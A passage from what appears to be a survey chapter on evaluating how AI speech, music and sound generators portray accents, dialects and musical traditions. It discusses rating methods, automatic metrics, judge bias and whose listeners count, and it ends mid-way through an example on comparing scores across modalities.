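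An evaluator could test whether a judge notices cultural mismatches by swapping the soundtracks of two clips that local people have approved, one of a Punjabi wedding dance and one of a southern Indian wedding dance. The pictures and the music stay the same, so a lower score would have to come from the new combinations.

Swapping the music might also spoil the timing, because the dancers' steps would no longer fall on the beat. As a control, the evaluator could give each clip the music of another dance from its own region. If the scores drop just as much, the judge is reacting to the timing rather than the culture. Local people should take the same test, and some of them would need to know both regions' dances. A group of three raters chosen only because they live in India might not include anyone who does.

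## Speech: accent, dialect and voice

A written story set in Glasgow can leave out how its narrator sounds, but a recording has to use a voice with some accent, and listeners use that accent to guess who is speaking. Teleki, Wenzel and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Cross-Community Agenda for Speech AI* that speech unavoidably signals things like group membership and health in ways that writing doesn't.

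Listeners who have met people from a mining town can infer from an accent that a speaker grew up there. Linguists call this indexing. Unlike a picture, an accent doesn't resemble what it indicates, so an evaluator has no photograph to check it against and must rely on what the judges have heard before.

Listeners also draw different conclusions from the same accent. For *It's not a representation of me*, Michel, Kaur and colleagues (2025) interviewed 26 English speakers about their accents and about AI clones of their voices. One British participant said a few words can be enough to tell whether somebody went to a private school. Another, from northern England, said people in the UK took the accent as a sign of low intelligence, while Americans took it as a sign of high intelligence. As with pictures, an evaluation of what an accent connotes therefore has to specify whose reaction it measures.

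Listeners also infer age and ethnicity. For *Me, Myself, and My Voice*, Weinberg, Hong and colleagues (2026) surveyed 53 people who speak through a device that reads out what they type, and interviewed six. One interviewee, a Black American man, said his device sounded like "a white man and a robot".

### What there is to check

An accent is a pattern of pronunciation, while a dialect also has its own words and grammar. In place of clothes and settings, judges of a voice can check:

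- **Pronunciation.** A clone may say a single word, such as "futile", differently from the person it copies.
- **Intonation.** One survey respondent couldn't make the device sound sarcastic.
- **Dialect words and grammar.** These usually come from the text, so a voice can read Scots words in an American accent.
- **Code-switching**, or moving between languages. One of Weinberg and colleagues' participants asked for a voice that mixes English with Mandarin, Hebrew and Yiddish. The generated voices skipped the Chinese or gave the English a Chinese accent, which the participant, who isn't Chinese, had not requested.
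- **Names and loanwords.** The same participant heard *jiaozi*, a kind of dumpling, come out as "yaoza".

Some failures only appear over a whole sentence. An Argentine participant heard a voice slip from an Argentine accent into neutral Spanish and back.

The test sentences limit what judges can find. Michel and colleagues used passages at a third-grade reading level, which is sensible for comparing voices but gives few chances to test how they pronounce, for example, a Yoruba surname. An evaluator who cares about names, loanwords or code-switching has to write them into the script, preferably with help from people who use them.

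Judgements of written dialect may not apply to speech either. In *Finding A Voice* (Finch, Paek and colleagues, 2025), speakers of African American English compared chatbots that used the dialect with ones that used standard English. The dialect chatbots often did worse in text, but spoken chatbots did better with dialect features and an African American voice.

### Naturalness ratings

The usual test of a synthetic voice is the mean opinion score. Listeners rate the naturalness of a clip from 1 to 5, and the evaluator averages the ratings. The instructions often don't define "natural", so a listener may mark down a foreign accent as if it were a technical fault.

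Onda, Fukayama and colleagues (2026), in *How Should We Evaluate Naturalness for Synthetic Speech with a Foreign Accent?*, measured this with recordings of real people, 20 Japanese learners of English and four Americans. They removed background noise, then used speech-processing software to make three more versions of each recording. The 320 listeners, half of them native speakers of English and half of Japanese, each received one of four instructions. The table shows the ratings for the recordings with only the noise removed.

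| Listeners rated how natural the speech was | English listeners: American / Japanese speakers | Gap | Japanese listeners: American / Japanese speakers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With no definition | 4.28 / 2.75 | 1.53 | 4.23 / 3.33 | 0.90 |
| As human speech | 3.95 / 2.89 | 1.06 | 4.00 / 3.65 | 0.35 |
| As native speech | 3.96 / 2.51 | 1.45 | 4.18 / 2.78 | 1.40 |
| As non-native speech | 3.96 / 2.91 | 1.05 | 3.54 / 3.10 | 0.44 |

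All the speakers were human, but when the instructions did not define "natural", the English listeners rated the Japanese speakers 1.53 points lower than the American speakers. The worst processing software lowered their ratings of the American speakers by only 0.59 points. Asking how human the speech sounded was the best of the four instructions, because it narrowed the gap and showed the differences between the software versions most clearly. A gap remained, some of which may reflect hesitant delivery, since the Japanese speakers were learning English.

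Listeners may penalize native speakers' regional accents less. In *CodecMOS-Accent*, Huang, Sanders and Cooper (2026) collected ratings of speech in ten English accents. For the human recordings, listeners who shared the speaker's accent gave an average naturalness score of 4.15 and other listeners gave 4.03, a difference that could be due to chance.

UTMOS, a widely used program that predicts naturalness ratings, is also biased against foreign accents. Its scores for the Japanese speakers rose with their proficiency in English (Spearman's correlation was 0.55 after noise removal). Onda and colleagues point out that developers also use such programs to select training data and to reward models during training, which could steer new voices towards native accents.

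A naturalness score can also fail to show that an accent has disappeared. Michel and colleagues recruited 250 people online to rate ready-made voices from two commercial services, Speechify and ElevenLabs. Listeners heard only voices labelled with their own accent, but were not told this. They chose each voice's accent from a list of five, and the table shows how often they chose the labelled accent.

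| Accent on the label | Speechify | ElevenLabs |
|---|---|---|
| American | 98% | 100% |
| British | 90% | 82% |
| Australian | 81% | 0% |
| African | 78% | 10% |
| Indian | 67% | 12% |

Most of the others thought they heard an American or British speaker. But quality scores, which averaged nine questions about naturalness and intelligibility, did not differ significantly between accents. None of the nine questions was about accent, so a pleasant American voice labelled Australian lost no points. ElevenLabs scored 0.29 points higher than Speechify overall. The team tested the services in 2024, and both may have improved since. The accent labels are also very broad, and a Nigerian who hears a Kenyan voice may reasonably hesitate to call it the same accent.

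### Word error rate

To test whether a voice is intelligible, evaluators often run its output through a speech recogniser and compare the transcript with a reference text. If *S* words are wrong, *D* are missing, *I* are extra and the reference has *N* words, then:

word error rate = (*S* + *D* + *I*) / *N*

Lower is better. *Task Vector in TTS* (2025) applies this measure to synthetic speech in Chinese dialects, alongside ratings from people who know them.

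In this invented example, an evaluator asks two systems to say "I don't know if she's going home" in Scots. System A reads the sentence in a standard English accent. System B correctly says "I dinnae ken if she's gaun hame."

| System | Reference text | Recogniser's transcript | Errors | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | I don't know if she's going home | I don't know if she's going home | 0 of 7 | 0% |
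| B | I don't know if she's going home | I dinnae ken if she's gaun hame | 4 of 7 | 57% |
| B | I dinnae ken if she's gaun hame | I didn't ken if she's going home | 3 of 7 | 43% |

In the second row, the recogniser makes no mistakes, and the errors counted come from a reference in the wrong dialect. The third row uses a Scots reference, but the recogniser turns three words into standard English. System A scores better in both rows, although it failed the task.

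One remedy is to have Scots speakers record the same sentences and compare the recogniser's error rates on their recordings and System B's. If it also gets 43% of the speakers' words wrong, the fault isn't in the synthetic voice. If its error rate is much lower for System B than for the speakers, the synthetic voice may have lost the dialect.

People also disagree about which transcript is correct. Teleki and colleagues report that people who stutter wanted control over whether a transcript keeps their repetitions, which led to a version of the measure based on verbatim transcripts. In another study, people with aphasia, a language disorder, preferred tidied transcripts.

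Word error rate can penalise an accent, but it can also fail to show whether a system has reproduced one. Huang and colleagues tested 15 voice-cloning systems and nine that only compress and restore speech. Across the systems, word error rate had almost no correlation (−0.07) with listeners' ratings of how well the accent matched. TorToiSe had a word error rate of only 0.12% but the third-lowest accent rating of the cloning systems, while VoiceStar had an error rate of 7.2% and the third-highest accent rating.

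Eleven of the cloning systems also had lower error rates than the human recordings (1.9%). This may not mean that cloning made the accents more standard, because two of the compression systems had error rates of about 0.6% on the same recordings. A few odd files could explain the difference.

### Accent classifiers

An accent classifier is a model trained on labelled recordings. It outputs a probability for each accent on its list, or an embedding that an evaluator can compare with a real speaker's. *Voxlect* (2025) introduced a classifier of this kind and tested it on synthetic speech in five Chinese dialects. Native speakers and the classifier both rated Cantonese highest and the Tianjin dialect lowest.

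A harder test gave weaker results. Zhong, Ross and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Utterance-Level Speaker Similarity*, recorded one man and one woman each from Scotland and Australia, then paired their sentences with synthetic versions. Forty-seven listeners from the speakers' own regions rated how similar the person and the accent sounded, and marked the parts of words where the accents differed. Clips that Voxlect placed closer to the original had fewer marks (correlation 0.46), but its distances were less closely related to the accent ratings (0.27). Another classifier, GenAID, barely predicted either. When the team compared distances and marks within sentences, no automatic measure had a correlation above 0.22. Voxlect might help an evaluator find bad clips, but it can't reliably identify which vowels a developer needs to fix.

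A classifier can also recognize only the accents in its training data. *Accent Vector* (2026) warns that models trained mainly on well-represented varieties of English may give unreliable scores for less common combinations of accent and language.

Exaggeration is another risk, since the strongest version of an accent is probably the easiest to classify. One of Michel and colleagues' Indian participants described a voice assistant's Indian accent as "extremely typical" and felt it bordered on mockery. Another of Weinberg and colleagues' Argentine participants removed the word *porteña* ("from Buenos Aires") from a prompt because it pulled the voice towards an urban accent he didn't want. A high classifier probability for "Indian" or "Argentine" would not reveal either problem.

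### Speaker similarity and flattened accents

Evaluators usually score cloned voices on speaker similarity, the cosine between embeddings of the clone and the original. The encoder that produces these embeddings is trained to tell speakers apart, which may not require much information about accent.

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Acoustic and Perceptual Differences Between Standard and Accented Speech*, cloned 20 speakers of standard Mandarin and 20 with heavy regional accents, using ElevenLabs, MiniMax and AnyVoice. With a common encoder called ECAPA-TDNN, the average distance between original and clone was 0.491 for accented speakers and 0.416 for standard ones. But recordings of the same accented person also differed more from one another, so the team subtracted that normal variation:

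clone divergence = (distance from original to clone) − (distance between originals)

The results were 0.074 and 0.079, a negligible difference, and four other encoders gave similar results. The 67 listeners, however, rated accented clones as less similar to the original speaker than standard clones, clearly so for two of the three services. They also found clones easier to understand than the originals, with a larger gain for accented speakers. The team suggests that cloning weakened the accents, which made the speech clearer to outsiders but less like the original speaker's.

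This accent flattening is a plausible explanation, but the accented speech came from a collection of conversations and the standard speech from one made for training synthetic voices. Cloning may have removed the untidiness of conversation as well as the accent. The team also excluded listeners from the accented speakers' dialect regions, so the study can't show whether people there found the clones clearer.

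Huang and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion about ECAPA-TDNN. Across their systems, its scores correlated with listeners' accent ratings at 0.90, compared with 0.81 for an accent classifier. For individual clips, the correlations were only 0.34 for ECAPA-TDNN and 0.31 for the classifier. The encoder may therefore be good enough to rank systems of very different quality, but not to judge whether one cloned voice has kept the speaker's accent.

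Some developers want to remove the speaker's accent. *Activation Steering for Accent-Neutralized Zero-Shot Text-To-Speech* (Yang and Hansen, 2026) uses a measure of speaker similarity that deliberately excludes accent. *Accent Analogy Guidance* (Cho and Lee, 2026) treats the original speaker's accent as a fault when a dubbed voice speaks another language. A similarity score is therefore of little use unless evaluators have decided whether accent is part of the voice.

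### Model judges that listen

Multimodal models can also score speech, and Cho and Lee used one to rate accents. *Louder, Longer, Livelier* (2026) cites controlled studies in which audio models relied on words or context instead of the sound, for example when identifying emotions. A model that does this might accept a Scots sentence spoken in an American accent because the words are Scots.

Audio models can also treat accents unequally. *The Voice Behind the Words* (2026) found that the helpfulness of one model's answers varied by 0.59 points with the user's accent. Southern British speakers got the most helpful answers and Eastern European speakers the least helpful. Scoring synthetic voices is a different task, but this result is a reason to test judges for the same bias. An evaluator could have the judge rate how human real people sound in recordings of one sentence read in different accents,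 and count any consistent gap between accents as the judge's error.

### Whose ears count

General listeners are cheap to recruit and can judge whether a voice is clear to strangers, but they are less reliable at judging whether an unfamiliar accent is right. Even when Onda and colleagues asked only how human the speech sounded, English listeners rated the Japanese speakers lower (2.89) than Japanese listeners did (3.65). All the speakers were human, so the higher rating was more accurate.

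Huang and colleagues similarly found that listeners rated accent similarity higher when they shared the speaker's accent, and suggest that people are more generous to familiar accents. In the human recordings, the accents being compared really were the same, so the higher ratings (4.83 against 4.65) could equally mean that listeners hear their own accent more accurately. Because 19 of the 25 listeners were American, the study provides little evidence about, for instance, how Welsh listeners rate Welsh voices.

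Members of the accent community can say what is wrong, but they have trouble separating accent from voice. Zhong and colleagues told listeners to judge the two separately, and the ratings still had a correlation of 0.71. For the Australian woman, one system received the lowest ratings for both voice and accent, yet listeners marked the fewest accent differences in its clips. It had reproduced her articulation in what sounded like somebody else's voice. Marking a transcript therefore seems a useful addition to ratings, as highlighting is for stories. Agreement on where the faults lay was low (Fleiss' kappa, another measure of agreement beyond chance, was between 0.18 and 0.23), so many listeners are needed to locate a problem.

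Accepting or rejecting a whole clip is easier. For *PolySpeech-100* (2026), two native linguists checked 500 synthetic dialect clips and accepted 92.4%, with a kappa of 0.78. *Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS* (2026) used a finer scale, with three native speakers rating each clip across 20 Chinese dialects. For authenticity, 66.7% of the ratings were "perfect", and most of the rest recorded mild errors. These percentages combine all 20 dialects, so the system could still speak one of them badly.

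Speakers are best at detecting clones of their own voice. Zhong and colleagues cite a study in which people distinguished recordings of themselves from synthetic copies with 87% accuracy, mainly by accent and prosody (the rhythm and melody of speech). Strangers miss some of these differences but aren't always fooled. In *VIPBench* (Tang, 2026), 1,290 listeners compared recordings of public figures. When a clone was paired with the real voice it copied, 41% of responses were that two different people were speaking.

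In Michel and colleagues' interviews, eight of the 26 speakers said Speechify's clone of their voice had neutralised their accent, and five said it had given them the wrong one. Six thought ElevenLabs had exaggerated theirs. The speakers knew which service had made each clone, which may have influenced them, but 250 other listeners who didn't know also rated ElevenLabs higher for copying accents (78.5% against 69%). Ready-made voices gave the reverse result, so testing one kind of voice can't replace testing the other.

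Speakers may prefer a voice that doesn't accurately reproduce their accent. A few participants liked their Speechify clones for presentations because the clones sounded polished and had less of an accent. An Argentine participant in Weinberg and colleagues' study had spoken for years through "Rodrigo", a Mexican voice. When he sent friends a new Argentine voice, they replied "ese no sos vos" ("that's not you"). A panel of Argentines might well have preferred the new voice, but he and his friends would still have had good reason to reject it.

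Teleki and colleagues propose asking three groups about a personal voice: its user, people who know the user, and strangers. A dialect voice for public announcements doesn't belong to one person, so people who have the accent should judge whether it is authentic, and strangers should judge only whether they can understand it. Averaging the groups' ratings would let a gain in clarity offset the loss of the accent.

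Cloning also changes how researchers run the test, because a good clone can impersonate the voice's owner. Michel and colleagues obtained consent, warned participants that hearing a clone might be distressing, and deleted their data after the analysis. Deletion protects participants, but it also prevents anyone from testing later models on the same voices. A team that wants to repeat its test needs permission at the start to keep the recordings and clone them again. It should also ask how close a copy people want, since 52% of responses in the interviews favoured a robotic clone that nobody would mistake for a human.

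## Music and environmental sound

Unlike a cloned voice or a picture of a saree, most instrumental music doesn't imitate or depict anything, so an evaluator can't check whether it shows its subject correctly. But a generated piece in a Hindustani raga, one of the melodic frameworks of North Indian classical music, is itself a piece of music, and musicians can judge whether it belongs to the tradition. Representing a culture in music therefore largely means following its musical practices. A piece can also borrow a few of those practices to suggest a place, as stock "Eastern" film music does, and the evaluator then judges what the music connotes.

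Several features carry a tradition. The failures in this table are invented.

| Feature | What it covers | A failure |
|---|---|---|
| Tuning | Exact pitches, including some between the keys of a piano | A note that should lie between two keys lands on one of them |
| Mode | The permitted notes, their importance and typical phrases | A raga's notes run up and down like a scale exercise |
| Metre | The pattern of beats, such as a South Asian tala, a repeating cycle | A seven-beat cycle turns into four beats to the bar |
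| Timbre | The sound of instruments and voices | A guitar plays a part meant for the oud, an Arabic lute |
| Ornament | Glides, slides and decorations | A singer steps between notes that a glide should join |
| Form | The order of sections and who leads | The band plays over the soloist instead of answering |
| Occasion | When and for whom people perform the music | A lament accompanies a wedding |

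### Right notes, wrong raga

*Exploratory Study Of Human-AI Interaction For Hindustani Music* (2024) cites a description of a raga as a combination of a scale and a tune. Two ragas can share a scale. With C as the tonic, or home note, Bhupali and Deshkar both use C, D, E, G and A, but Bhupali centres on E and Deshkar on A, higher in the octave, and each has its own phrases. Musicians traditionally perform Bhupali in the evening and Deshkar in the morning. A generator that responds to a request for Bhupali with the phrases of Deshkar has produced the wrong raga, even though every note is in the right scale.

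Kader, Sazzad and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring LLMs for South Asian Music Understanding and Generation*, found the same gap in melodies that language models wrote as notation. They gave nine models lyrics by Rabindranath Tagore and Kazi Nazrul Islam, whose Bengali songs form two distinct styles. Three people with formal training in music theory judged 20 melodies per model. Of Gemini 2.5 Pro's melodies, 95% sounded South Asian but only 40% had the requested style. Some models kept to the prescribed scale 99–100% of the time but had style accuracy as low as 0%.

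The automatic measures could hardly have detected this. One was the share of notes in the scale, and another was pitch entropy, which measures how evenly a melody uses its notes. Shuffling the notes of a Tagore song would change neither score. The 40% is uncertain too, because it is eight of 20 melodies and the notation can't record the glides and fine tuning that help identify a style. The models were also older ones by the time the study appeared.

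Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly answered 90.8% of Kader and colleagues' multiple-choice questions on music theory. As with stories, a model can state the facts about a tradition correctly without being able to use them.

Tuning can go wrong in a similar way. In the Arabic mode (maqam) bayati, the second note is about 150 cents above the tonic, halfway between two piano keys (a semitone is 100 cents). In *MazzikaAI*, Du, Abdeljaouad and colleagues (2026) built a system that accompanies a live player by continually rewriting the prompt for Google's music generator Lyria RealTime. They replayed one recorded performance with a prompt that described bayati in detail and with one that named a generic Western scale.

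When the lead melody was near the second note, it fell in the correct range, between 125 and 175 cents, in 59.4% of 650 measured moments with the bayati prompt and 24.1% of 1,530 without it. That is about 386 and 369 moments, from sets of recordings of about equal length, so the prompt seems mainly to have removed wrong versions of the second note rather than added correct ones. In the sound as a whole, the half-flat note never became a stable part of the scale.

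Software may also lack a category for the right answer. Du and colleagues used a tagger to identify which instruments were playing, but it has no label for the oud, and they warn that it may have counted plucked strings as a cello.

A better check would look for phrases. *Explainable Deep Learning Analysis for Raga Identification in Indian Art Music* (2024) reports a classifier for 12 ragas with an F1 score of 0.89, where 1 is perfect. The passages it relied on overlapped considerably with those that experts had marked. *Computational Raga Recognition* (2026) uses features defined by music theory instead of learned ones, but its evidence comes from a single raga, Yaman. Either method could help screen generated pieces. The 12-raga classifier would need a "none" option, because otherwise it would assign one of the 12 even to a piece that isn't in any of them.

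### Training data and adaptation

An early explanation for such failures was a lack of recordings. In *Music for All*, Mehta, Chauhan and colleagues (2025) examined the datasets used in music generation research and found that 5.7% of the hours were non-Western music. They then tried to adapt existing generators to Hindustani classical music and Turkish makam, which is related to the Arabic modes, by training small added modules on a modest amount of music.

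For makam, the adaptation improved the Fréchet audio distance of the generator Mustango from 8.65 to 2.57, but listeners ranked the adapted version lower. The lower distance may reflect superficial similarity to makam recordings. *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* (Modrzejewski, Kurkowska and Herremans, 2026) reports that the distance generally correlates weakly with people's musical preferences. The listeners' rankings are also weak evidence, because Mehta and colleagues had only two keen listeners per genre, who heard ten-second clips.

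Among later studies, *Exploring Adapter Design Tradeoffs for Low Resource Music Generation* (2025) compares designs for adapter modules, and *CultureMERT* (2025) continues training a music encoder on more musical traditions. Du and colleagues changed only the generator's prompts. None of this work establishes how well the commercial song generators people use handle the world's music.

### A comparison across 79 countries

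In *Bias Beyond Borders*, Solak, Grötschla and colleagues (2025) tested the commercial generators Suno, Udio, Mureka and Riffusion. They took artists from the music database MusicBrainz, added information from Wikipedia, and matched each artist with up to ten of their most viewed tracks on YouTube. They capped the number of artists per country at 374 to keep a few countries from dominating, and left out artists who make only instrumental music.

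For each artist, Google's Gemini wrote a style description and new lyrics. The description for one Turkish band listed Turkish folk, Sufi and arabesque music, Anatolian rock, vocal harmonies and satirical lyrics. Each generator then made songs from these texts. The resulting dataset, GlobalDISCO, has about 73,000 generated tracks and 93,000 real ones, with lyrics in 147 languages.

The team computed embeddings with three encoders (PANNs, CLAP and MuQ-MuLan) and used the Fréchet distance and Kernel Audio Distance to measure how far each country's generated tracks were from its real ones. Regional averages were worst overall for Sub-Saharan Africa, Northern Africa and Southern Asia, and best for Northern America.

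The next table, calculated from the published kernel distances, shows each region's distance divided by Western Europe's. It gives the lowest and highest results from the three encoders.

| Region | Mureka | Suno | Udio | Riffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eastern Asia | 1.1–1.3 | 1.5–1.6 | 1.6–2.5 | 1.7–2.1 |
| Southern Asia | 1.4–1.5 | 2.0–2.3 | 1.4–2.9 | 1.3–1.7 |
| Northern Africa | 1.3–1.6 | 1.6–2.1 | 1.8–4.6 | 1.1–1.6 |
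| Sub-Saharan Africa | 1.4–1.5 | 1.7–1.9 | 1.9–3.8 | 1.6–2.3 |

Every figure is above 1, so the direction of the gap doesn't depend on the encoder, but its size does. Udio's distance for Northern Africa is 1.8 or 4.6 times its distance for Western Europe, depending on the encoder. The worst region also varies by generator. For Riffusion, it is Eastern Asia with two of the three encoders.

Regional genres mostly did worse than popular ones. Soukous, a dance music from Central Africa, was among the hardest, but so was Australian pub rock. K-pop and southern hip hop scored close to the mainstream genres. Solak and colleagues then measured whether generated tracks in the six worst-scoring regional genres were closer to real examples of the genre or to real pop and rock. Mureka's tracks were closer to pop and rock in five of the six. Suno's ghazals, sung settings of a South Asian form of love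 poetry, were closer to real pop than to real ghazals. This is better evidence of a cultural failure than a large distance from the requested genre alone, because it shows what replaced that genre.

The distances could have other causes, though. If the popular recordings from a region are older or rougher than a generator's polished output, an encoder may react to the recording quality. The prompts may also be worse for some regions, since a short English Wikipedia article gives Gemini less information about an artist. As a control, an evaluator could split each country's real tracks into two halves by artist, measure the distance between the halves, and subtract it as a baseline. This baseline would be higher for a country whose own music varies a lot.

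Human listening played only a small part in the evaluation. Solak and colleagues published examples in which listeners agreed that a track sounded closer to the mainstream than to the intended artist, but they selected those examples for that reason. The generators date from 2025, so current versions may do better.

### The same clips in three countries

The same music may mean different things to different audiences. Spanio, Zampini and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Cross-cultural evaluation of taste—sound correspondences in AI-generated music*, using the tastes people tend to associate with certain sounds, such as sweetness with high notes. They fine-tuned the generator MusicGen to turn the words "sweet", "sour", "bitter" and "salty" into music, then played clips from it to 140 people in Japan, 117 in Italy and 104 in Argentina.

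In the first task, listeners compared clips from the fine-tuned and original versions. Argentines and Italians slightly preferred the fine-tuned version, and Japanese listeners had no preference. In the second task, listeners rated fine-tuned clips from 1 to 5 on 12 qualities: the four tastes, six emotions, hot and cold.

The average rating was 2.69 in Japan but only 1.98 in Argentina and 1.97 in Italy. Japanese listeners also chose 1 or 5 about half as often as the others. To remove such habits, the team standardised each person's ratings:

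standardised rating = (rating − that person's average) / that person's standard deviation

The overall difference between countries then disappeared, as it had to, because the formula gives every person an average of zero, whatever they heard. The team attributes much of the original gap to how people use rating scales, but the disappearance isn't evidence for this. A better reason to suspect it is that Japanese listeners gave higher ratings to both pleasant and unpleasant emotions.

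The remaining differences, which are more informative, concern sourness and bitterness. Everyone tended to hear soft, smooth clips as sweet. Rough, dissonant clips sounded sour to Italians and bitter to Argentines, while Japanese listeners associated roughness with both. For Italians, roughness correlated at 0.36 with sourness and 0.07 with bitterness. For Argentines, it correlated at 0.07 with sourness and 0.40 with bitterness.

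Culture may not explain this. The average age was 27 in Japan and 42 in Argentina, and the main analysis didn't adjust for age. Listeners also answered in their own languages, so they may have heard the same thing but used the words for "sour" and "bitter" differently. The clips were also ambiguous, since listeners as a whole heard only 39 of the 100 as the intended taste. Still, anyone who tests what a piece of music suggests should report results by audience before averaging them, and standardise ratings only when the question is about patterns rather than overall levels.

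### Text, audio or what the generator has learned

MusicGen reads prompts with a text encoder trained on English, and Spanio and colleagues believe the generator's own bias is limited to this interface. In their view, the learned audio representation "shows no evident incompleteness or comparable bias", even though most of the training music was Western. They offer this as an interpretation and did not test it.

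When Du and colleagues changed only the words of a prompt, the same generator's output moved closer to bayati, which is some evidence that the text plays a role. But even when the prompt spelled out the mode, the generator couldn't produce a stable half-flat second. Participants in *Exploratory Study Of Human-AI Interaction For Hindustani Music* used a model trained only on Hindustani music but complained that it didn't keep to the raga, and two said it sometimes sounded like Carnatic music. Neither English prompts nor Western training data can easily explain these complaints.

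The encoders that Papaioannou and colleagues tested scored lower on Carnatic music than on a Western collection, which suggests that learned audio representations can have gaps too. This evidence is indirect because those encoders analyse music, and a generator may represent sound differently. Even a generator that can represent a sound may rarely produce it.

Two experiments could separate these possibilities. An evaluator could first compress a Carnatic recording into the generator's internal format and reconstruct it. If trained listeners find the glides and tuning intact, the format is good enough. The evaluator could then give the generator the first minute of the recording, with no text, and have it continue. If the continuation drifts from the raga, the problem lies in what the generator has learned. If it stays in the raga but written requests for the same raga fail, the text interface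 is the likely cause.

### Failures that nobody hears in one song

A music generator can make too many songs in C major with piano, drums and bass, even though no single song like that is objectionable. *MADLIBS* (Keating, Schaffer and colleagues, 2026) looked for patterns like this in three open generators, MusicGen, ACE-Step and DiffRhythm. It used five methods of producing prompts, ranging from leaving the prompt blank to filling sentence templates with musical words, and each method supplied 10,000 prompts to each generator. The team compared the resulting instrumental music with 10,000 human-made tracks from Jamendo, a site for freely licensed music.

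The generators overused common keys such as C and G major, and ACE-Step almost never used some others. They also used piano, drums and bass guitar too often, and their loudness varied less than that of human-made music. Changing the prompting method typically altered the results only a quarter to a third as much as changing the generator. Users who write careful prompts may therefore have less influence over these features than they think.

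Detecting such patterns can take a large sample, so a listening panel could miss them. For example, about 7.2% of the Jamendo tracks contained a silence, compared with 0.3% of MusicGen's. The chance that ten human-made tracks would all lack a silence is 47% (0.928¹⁰ ≈ 0.47), so ten MusicGen clips without one would mean little. With 100 human-made tracks, the chance falls below 0.1%. Some of the difference between Jamendo and MusicGen may come from length, since MusicGen's clips lasted only 30 seconds.

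ACE-Step, the newest of the three, followed its prompts best according to CLAP but had the least varied output. A test that scores one clip at a time would score it highly for following prompts without detecting the low variety.

Keating and colleagues didn't compare musical traditions, and their tools would make that difficult. Software that labels every piece major or minor can't correctly label one in bayati, which is neither. But the design would suit a cultural test. An evaluator could generate thousands of Moroccan wedding songs and count the modes, rhythms and instruments, provided that Moroccan musicians first helped choose the categories and checked that the software could recognise them.

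### Environmental sound

Thunder, sirens and market noise are easier to check than music because evaluators can compare them with recordings of their real sources, much as they can compare a generated landmark with photographs. Morse, Naderi and colleagues (2025), in *Expressive Range Characterization of Open Text-to-Audio Models*, asked three generators for 100 clips of each of 50 sounds and compared them with 40 real recordings of each sound. For "thunder", MMAudio tended to add rain, while Stable Audio Open usually produced a distinct clap within the first two seconds.

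A comparison of three audio generators with real recordings covered variety in pitch, loudness and timbre. AudioLDM 2's clips had 43% of the recordings' variance in timbre. All three generators' clips varied more in pitch than the recordings did, but this isn't necessarily good, because a clip of the wrong sound also increases the variance.

The study didn't cover culture or place. Its list of 50 sounds includes church bells but no call to prayer, so a generator could do well on all of them and still be poor at the sounds of many cities. "Siren" would make a simple cultural test, because emergency vehicles sound different from country to country and a generator has to produce some pattern when the prompt doesn't specify one. An evaluator could ask for 100 sirens and count how often each country's pattern appears, then add the name of a city and see whether the sound changes correctly. The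 city's residents could judge this without musical training, though a whole street scene would again raise questions about what is missing or stereotyped.

### Who can judge the music

Trained musicians are the obvious judges of tuning, mode and ornament, but an expert in Hindustani music may not be an expert in Carnatic music. *Explainable Deep Learning Analysis for Raga Identification in Indian Art Music* notes that experts may also disagree about which phrases identify a raga. Kader and colleagues' three judges agreed little about style (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.21). At least two of them chose the same label for 92% of the melodies, but if they had chosen at random among the three labels, this would have happened for about 78%.

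Musicians can also find faults by playing with a system. Two experts who performed with Du and colleagues' system noticed that the accompaniment kept its own tempo instead of following theirs. Someone who heard only the recording might have blamed the pianist for the timing mismatch.

Clip length limits what even an expert can judge. At a slow 30 beats a minute, one cycle of a 16-beat tala lasts 32 seconds. An expert can judge timbre and some of the tuning from a ten-second clip, but not whether the full cycle is correct. Full performances take much longer to rate, so a panel could judge tuning from excerpts and use complete pieces only for metre and form.

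Ordinary listeners from the tradition can judge things that a theory test doesn't cover, such as whether a song would suit a wedding. They may be unable to name the mode, and they may like a polished pop version that a specialist rejects. The listeners' and the specialist's reactions are both worth recording, under separate questions. Individual listeners are also inconsistent. In the taste study, alpha within each country was between 0.10 and 0.19, so an evaluation of connotation needs many listeners.

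Automatic predictors of musical quality match human preferences poorly. *From Aesthetics to Human Preferences* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) found that the best of four such scores matched people's choice of the more musical clip in only 62.3% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. One score, for production complexity, tended to be higher for music with punchy drums and synthesisers, which would put a tradition of unaccompanied singing at a disadvantage. *The Moving Drone* (2026), based on its first author's practice of Hindustani music, criticises benchmarks more generally for rewarding high fidelity and realism at the expense of experimental and culturally informed work.

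Mehta, Chauhan and colleagues, in *Who Gets Heard?*, identify creators, distributors and listeners as groups affected by bias in music systems. Some communities reserve certain songs for particular people, places or ceremonies. For sacred or restricted music, an evaluator also needs to consult its custodians, the people with authority over who may perform or hear it. Skilled musicians who aren't custodians may be able to judge whether an imitation is accurate, but they can't give permission for it.

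Here, a rating scale for authenticity could give its highest scores to the imitations that do the most harm. The evaluator should therefore ask custodians for permission before anyone generates clips, since making the music and playing it to a panel may already break the rules. If they refuse, the evaluator should leave that repertoire out and report the refusal. A generator that declines to imitate the repertoire should not lose points for poor coverage.

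## Whether scores from different modalities can be compared

A company that offers an image generator and a video generator may want to know which portrays Kerala worse. Suppose people from Kerala judge both, and the image generator scores 0.64 and the video generator 0.47. The company can't tell from these scores alone whether the video generator is worse, because the video test may be harder or its judges stricter.

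Psychologists have a similar problem when they give one questionnaire to different groups. According to *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025), they often check for measurement invariance to find out whether a test is biased against some group, such as non-native English speakers. A test is invariant if it measures the same thing on the same scale in both settings, which here are pictures and video clips.

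### Three levels of invariance

A simple model assumes that, apart from random error, a score rises in a straight line with the quality it measures:

score = intercept + loading × quality

The intercept is the score of an output whose quality is zero. The loading is how much the score rises when quality rises by one unit. Psychologists usually distinguish three levels of invariance, each stricter than the one before.

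| Level | What has to be the same in both media | What an evaluator can then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Same structure | Which criteria belong together and what quality they reflect | The order of systems within each medium |
| Same loadings | The structure and the loadings | Differences, such as how much each system has improved |
| Same intercepts | The structure, the loadings and the intercepts | The scores themselves |

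In an invented example, both of the company's generators have a quality of 0.6, but the tests have different intercepts and loadings:

image score = 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.6 = 0.64

video score = 0.05 + 0.70 × 0.6 = 0.47

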